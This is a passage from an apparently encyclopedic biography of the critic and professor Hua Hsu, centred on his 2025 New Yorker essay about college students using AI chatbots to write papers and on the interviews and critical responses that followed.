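Bard College, in Annandale-on-Hudson, announced on February 15, 2022, seven months before the memoir came out, that it had hired Hsu as a professor of literature. The job came with tenure and began in the 2022–23 academic year, after he had spent fifteen years at Vassar. Bard has small classes, as Vassar does. The dean, Deirdre d'Albertis, expected him to strengthen its offerings in American studies, Asian studies, literature and "Written Arts", Bard's name for creative writing. Bard's faculty page also lists popular culture, subcultures and literary nonfiction among his academic interests.

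As a student at Berkeley, Hsu wanted to absorb as much Marx and Freud as he could, but he now thinks his own students need something else from him. In 2024 he told Olunkwa that students arrive with access to all that, and that some twenty-year-olds on Twitter understand the concepts better than he does. He tries instead to get students away from ready-made frameworks and find out what they actually think. If a student dismisses some songs on an album as "skips", he also wants to know why the student doesn't skip the others. He rarely talks about himself in class, because he doesn't want to shape students' expectations of their own lives too much.

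He was also writing less criticism. He told Olunkwa that he had more or less stopped writing about music full-time a couple of years earlier, after two songs by the British singer PinkPantheress. He liked them because they reminded him of jungle, a fast British dance music from the 1990s. But they had become popular through TikTok, which he barely used, and he couldn't explain why most people liked them. This was a serious problem for him because, as a critic, he cares more about why something exists than whether it is good. He also thought younger writers should have the space.

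Hsu's next book, *Impostor Syndrome*, is an essay collection that he owes Doubleday. It is named after the fear of being exposed as a fake, which psychologists described in successful women in the 1970s. Hsu wanted to use the idea to think about immigrants, writing as a performance of authority, and teaching, where he feels perhaps a quarter step ahead of his students. Some of *Stay True* was originally part of the collection. In 2022 he told Barnes & Noble that *Impostor Syndrome* was "really just a title right now", and in 2026 Bard's faculty page still listed it as in progress.

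Hsu has gone back to making zines. Digging out his old ones reminded him of the pleasure of making things, and after finishing the memoir he started a new series about music and life, "Suspended in Time". He also publishes "Magazines", a newsletter about the cultural history of magazines. Civitella Ranieri, which runs an artists' residency in Italy, chose him as a writing fellow for 2024. New York University's Asian/Pacific/American Institute lists him as a visiting scholar for 2026–27. His project there is about a community of Asian diasporic artists who worked in New York between the 1960s and the 1990s.

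## Writing about AI in college, 2025 and 2026

Hsu assigns papers as an English professor. He told the radio host Brian Lehrer in WNYC's *What Students Lose When ChatGPT Writes Their Essays* that the job requires making people write about things they might never have chosen to read. By 2025, students could use generative AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text or images on request, to do that work. Hsu spent several months talking to college students about this. The New Yorker published his essay online on June 30, 2025, as "What Happens After A.I. Destroys College Writing?" and in print in the July 7 and 14 issue as "The End of the Essay".

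Hsu had almost certainly written about AI once before, in a column on the electronic musician Holly Herndon. The New Yorker ran it in May 2019, ten days after she released her album *Proto*. Herndon made the album with her partner, Mat Dryhurst, and a choir of friends in Berlin. According to The Fader (2019), the choir included Spawn, a singing AI that the couple had spent several years "raising" in their apartment. It would have been hard to write about Herndon that month without mentioning Spawn. But her use of AI was nearly the opposite of what Hsu later found in colleges, because she took on years of extra work to get a machine to sing with people.

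His views on streaming were closer to the later essay. In April 2024 he told Olunkwa that any analysis of music had to include Spotify, and that the industry wanted to exploit creativity while devaluing it. That December he reviewed *Mood Machine*, Liz Pelly's critical book about the company. He also told Olunkwa that he likes it when his records skip, because perfection is boring. He was discussing Theo Parrish, a DJ who still plays a lot of vinyl, and the idea that a dancer who hears a skip shares a moment of human imperfection with the DJ.

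### Students and teachers in the essay

The essay opens with two students at New York University whom Hsu calls Alex and Eugene. He told WNYC that he liked them a lot and considered them typical. Both were interested in business and accounting, and both had put effort into avoiding any work they didn't want to do. Alex was artistic and had once hoped to make art, but he didn't care about his art history class. Hsu estimated from conversation that Claude and ChatGPT did maybe 90% of the work for Alex, who said he retained very little.

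Longreads quotes a student, evidently Eugene, on a friend who used AI for an art history essay: "It's cheating, but I don't think it's, like, cheating." He explained that the friend was only fulfilling requirements. In *AI and college writing*, a blog post about Hsu's essay, Michael Leddy (2025) mentions a student who had Claude write two papers and told Hsu that he couldn't state the thesis of either. The papers got an A-minus and a B-plus. The grades are at least as worrying as the forgetting, because they show that a teacher could assess both papers without finding out whether the student understood them.

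There is some experimental support for this forgetting. In June 2025, MIT researchers reported that people who wrote short test essays with ChatGPT's help struggled to quote what they had just written. beSpacific's *Large Language Muddle* excerpts a September 2025 editorial by the editors of the literary magazine n+1 that summarized the study. Writing a test essay is different from taking a course, though, so the result can't show how much a student like Alex loses over four years.

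No one knows how typical Alex is, either. Hsu told WNYC that he didn't think there were firm statistics, although everyone he talked to seemed to use AI in some capacity. The n+1 editorial said that 42% of undergraduates used AI at least once a week and that anywhere from 50% to 90% had used it to cheat. Genovese (2026), in *The Cures for AI Are Killing Us*, cites a later figure from the writer Stephen Marche, who joked that when 86% of college students admit to using AI regularly, the other 14% are lying. "Once a week" and "regularly" aren't the same measure, so these numbers can't show how fast use has grown. Hsu's impression that nearly everyone was using AI looks right in 2026, and his doubt about the statistics also holds up for cheating, where the estimates vary so widely.

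Some of the students in the essay had less reason to hide how they used AI. Steven Krause noticed in *Hua Hsu's "New Yorker" Essay on AI is a Good Reading Assignment* that one used it more or less as a search engine and that others used it to study, in ways he teaches in his own writing classes at Eastern Michigan University.

Hsu also interviewed teachers. Some were going back to blue books, the booklets in which American students write exams by hand in class. Students can't consult a chatbot there, so the teacher knows who did the writing. Siva Vaidhyanathan, a media scholar at the University of Virginia, suggested going further: "Maybe we go all the way back to 450 B.C.," roughly the age of Socrates, who taught by talking to people. KQED's *What A.I. Means for College Writing*, in the introduction to its interview with Hsu, lists oral exams among the alternatives, along with courses that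 include AI from the start.

Dan Melzer, who directs the first-year writing program at the University of California, Davis, argued for teaching writing as a process. A student plans a paper, drafts it, gets comments and revises, and the teacher follows each stage instead of seeing only the final version. A student can use a chatbot to fake any one stage, but explaining why the second draft differs from the first requires having thought about it. Krause says that nearly everyone in his field has been recommending this approach for fifty years. The method takes a lot of a teacher's time, which is easier to find in a class of fifteen than in one of several hundred.

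Krause also thinks blue books are a bad idea, and Genovese's September 2026 article gives a reason. Genovese imagines an English department in 2030 reading applications for graduate study. The applicants wrote every word themselves, but each argument falters after a few pages, because their professors had replaced the take-home essay with half-hour exercises on paper. This is speculative but plausible, since sustaining an argument for twenty pages is a separate skill that nobody can practice in an hour. Genovese adds that the new assignments don't keep AI out. Students have handed in AI-written versions of "personal" work, and they can prepare for a handwritten exam from an AI summary of a book they haven't read.

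Hsu admits in the essay that his own position is unusual. Cheating on a major paper, he writes, is less likely at Bard than turning it in a year late, which one of the students had recently done. He told WNYC that a small liberal arts college has room for difficult back-and-forth conversations with students. He doesn't give lectures for 500 to 700 people, but he said he could imagine much of this getting lost in one.

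### Why writing matters to him

Hsu concedes that the midterm essay may be "a quaint worry" beside AI's effects on the environment and on jobs. But in a passage that appears in Bard College's *Hua Hsu in the New Yorker*, he argues that people have never needed writing more. They write e-mails, texts, angry comments and customer-service chats, as well as whatever they write at work. He writes that "the way we write shapes our thinking." This is close to his own experience with *Stay True*, which he had to write to find out what it was.

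He then tests the idea against a comparison between AI and GPS that people over forty kept making to him. London cabdrivers who memorized the city's streets developed an unusually large posterior hippocampus, a part of the brain important for long-term memory and the sense of space. Hsu supposes that most people would still rather have a faster trip than a better memory. He asks what is worth preserving, what people are comfortable giving up for efficiency, and whether students who use AI might be arriving at their destinations sooner.

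Leddy answers this well by pointing out that AI speeds up making something to hand in for a grade, which isn't the same as speeding up learning. A passenger only wants to arrive and doesn't much care whether the driver used a map, but a student is there to be changed by the work, and nobody else can do it for them. Leddy cites the writer Ted Chiang, who compared using ChatGPT for assignments to taking a forklift into the weight room. A WNYC listener sent in the same comparison during Hsu's interview.

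### On the radio

Hsu was more direct with Lehrer than in the published passages of the essay. He said he didn't believe students had become lazier. He hadn't wanted to do plenty of things in college either, he said, and many of them "didn't really yield magic". Lehrer admitted he might have used AI to get through zoology.

Lehrer asked whether this was a moral panic, and Hsu thought the panic was partly justified. Required courses used to make students grind away at something like a Shakespeare paper, and now and then a student would learn something almost by accident. That no longer happens if students don't even try. The essay makes the same case for humanities teaching, where an idea mentioned in passing may become meaningful to a student years later. The claim is hard to test because nobody counts such moments, and Hsu himself says that much of the grinding led nowhere.

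Listeners drew opposite conclusions from this. One texted that the whole point of a liberal education is learning things outside one's major, while another wondered whether colleges should rethink required courses. Hsu had heard the second suggestion from quite a few people. The argument is that if Alex sees no need for a well-rounded education, he shouldn't have to take English. But Hsu found abolishing requirements somewhat extreme, because it would make all of college vocational.

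Rafiq, a high-school teacher in Brooklyn, said that colleges and schools should assess thinking instead of the ability to gather information, and should prepare students to be citizens. Hsu loved that he said citizens and not workers or consumers. Hsu blamed some of the trouble on the relentless testing of children. Many of the students he interviewed said they were surprised to finally have room to think deeply in college, because until then they had been collecting grades to get in. Hsu said it's far harder to rethink the purpose of education at eighteen than to learn it earlier.

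Hsu thinks AI offers the feeling of being an expert. He told Lehrer that risk, doubt, failure and the ability to admit ignorance are fundamental to being human, and that a false sense of mastery gets harder to unlearn with age. In class he makes a more practical argument. In a passage that Longreads quotes, he tells students that nobody will have to read their writing after college, so they should use the chance to say what they really think.

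Professors who grade with AI create a serious difficulty for any teacher who wants to defend the essay, since a student has little reason to struggle over a paper that the professor won't read. Sarah, a caller from New Jersey, had gone back to college for a second degree and done all her own work, sometimes fifty assignments a week, until she realized that many of her professors were grading with AI. One automated comment called a deliberate juxtaposition in her paper a disjointed phrase. Hsu asked whether this had shown her that the assignment was busywork to begin with, and she said yes. He mentioned a former colleague, the philosopher Barry Lam, who playfully threatens students that he'll use AI to grade if enough of them use it to write.

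Hsu was struck that she still wanted to own her work. He had asked undergraduates how they would feel if a ChatGPT paper got a lower grade than they thought it deserved. Many didn't seem very attached to the paper and thought of themselves as project managers or collaborators.

Hsu said that students' use of AI is not plagiarism in the old sense, which meant paying someone $20 for a paper or pasting in another person's text. With AI there is often no original to copy, and students who grew up with Google and Grammarly see ChatGPT as an extension of those tools. But he thought there was probably "a considerable amount of dishonesty" in it, and that students had some moral qualms, though not enough to stop.

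The best case for AI came from a texter with dysgraphia, a disorder that makes writing difficult. Professors in two degree programs had graded this person on grammar instead of knowledge of the subject. During a second master's degree, AI helped the texter show that knowledge. Hsu didn't respond, because Lehrer moved on to the question about plagiarism. The text complicates Hsu's claim that writing shapes thinking, because this person seems to have done the thinking first and then struggled to write it down. It doesn't refute the claim, since most students who use AI don't have dysgraphia, but it is a reason not to make everyone write by hand, which would penalize people who do.

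Hsu repeatedly brought up the role of adults. He said that colleges had been trying to legislate AI tools away a year earlier, and that many were now forming partnerships with the companies that make them. This put students in a strange position. His description fits at least Harvard College in 2026. The historian Jill Lepore, a critic of the change, reports in *Artificial Education* (2026) that Harvard College's dean recommended encouraging students to use AI even in writing-intensive classes. Lepore contrasts Harvard with MIT, where a committee warned in August 2026 that many uses of AI "deprive students of the opportunity to learn".

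Hsu considered dependence on AI a far bigger problem for society than for schools. Lehrer was more hopeful, having noticed that Google's AI summaries tended to draw on reputable sources instead of propaganda. Hsu replied that a lot of research showed language models were starting to hallucinate, or make things up, more often. He had some basis for this when he said it, since OpenAI had reported in spring 2025 that its new o3 model made up more than its predecessor on a test of questions about people. But the remark turned out to be a poor description of where the technology was going. The leading models of late 2026 still make mistakes, but they are far more capable than the ones Hsu's students used. His argument about education doesn't depend on the models being bad, however, because a chatbot that never made mistakes would be an even more tempting way to avoid doing the reading.

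### What readers made of it

Krause saw the online headline and "was ready to hate" the essay, but he praised it for taking the anxieties of students and teachers seriously, without treating students as constant cheaters or teachers as hopelessly out of touch. He still thought both titles were wrong. In a later reading note, *Hua Hsu, "The End of the Essay"*, he says that Hsu argues neither for nor against AI and doesn't think it will end or destroy writing. Hsu probably didn't write the headlines. He told Olunkwa in 2024 that he didn't think he had written one in fifteen years, because he was bad at it.

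Krause also complained that Hsu doesn't cite the studies he mentions. Magazines normally leave out citations, but this makes the evidence harder to check, and Krause considered having his students track down the studies. He wanted to use the essay to start what he calls "the AI talk". More than half of the students he had informally polled said their other professors had told them nothing about AI.

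Leddy was less impressed. The New Yorker had promised "an opportunity to reëxamine the purpose of higher education", but he found many anecdotes and little reexamination. He also objected to the contrast between teachers who require handwriting and teachers who value process, since a student can easily draft and revise by hand. Both criticisms seem fair. Hsu went somewhat further on WNYC, where he said education should produce people, not a workforce, and considered what would happen without requirements. But he didn't say how a college should change to do that, and he told Lehrer there was no single answer.

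The most hostile criticism, n+1's *Large Language Muddle* (2025), was of a whole genre, which its editors call the "AI-and-I essay", in which a writer watches AI threaten the writer's own trade. The editors found these essays repetitive and took a swipe at the security and prestige of a New Yorker staff job. They also objected to defending human beings by listing their weaknesses, asking, "Are our worst qualities the best we can do?" (quoted on hsu.cy, 2025, a site unconnected with Hua Hsu). They wanted a direct attack on AI as the weaker and cruder machine.

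The objection applies to Hsu's sentence that "it is risk, doubt, and failure that make us human", which is a rather thin definition of humanity because a machine can fail too. The sentence works better as a remark about teaching, which is how he used it with Lehrer, because a student who can't admit to not knowing something has no reason to find out. The editors' own strategy would also have been risky for a teacher, because if the reason to write your own essay is that the machine writes badly, that reason gets weaker every time the machine improves.

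### Since the essay

Teachers have kept using the essay to start discussions. On November 17, 2025, Columbia Journalism School hosted a dramatic reading of it, followed by a guided audience discussion about AI in and out of the classroom, according to Columbia University's *What Happens After A.I. Destroys College Writing?* (2025). Krause also assigned it, listing it among the readings on his winter 2026 course site, *Writing, Rhetoric, and AI*.

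Hsu spoke at Columbia on April 9, 2026, on the panel *Higher Education in the Age of AI*. The Society of Fellows and Heyman Center for the Humanities asked the speakers to consider where AI helps learning and where it diminishes it, whether it makes different people think in standard ways, and what it means to teach thinking with tools that corporations control. Another speaker, Preston Parker, was a sophomore who had founded Columbia's chapter of the Luddite Club, where students meet without their phones. The organizers planned to record the event, but no recording or account of Hsu's remarks seems to be public.

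Hsu doesn't appear to have published another essay on AI by December 2026. He also doesn't seem to have taken a public position on AI regulation or on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. He came closest on WNYC, when he said that "reorienting society around reliance on these tools is quite dangerous". He was talking about people who trust a machine that gives them the answers they want to hear, and he didn't call for government action.
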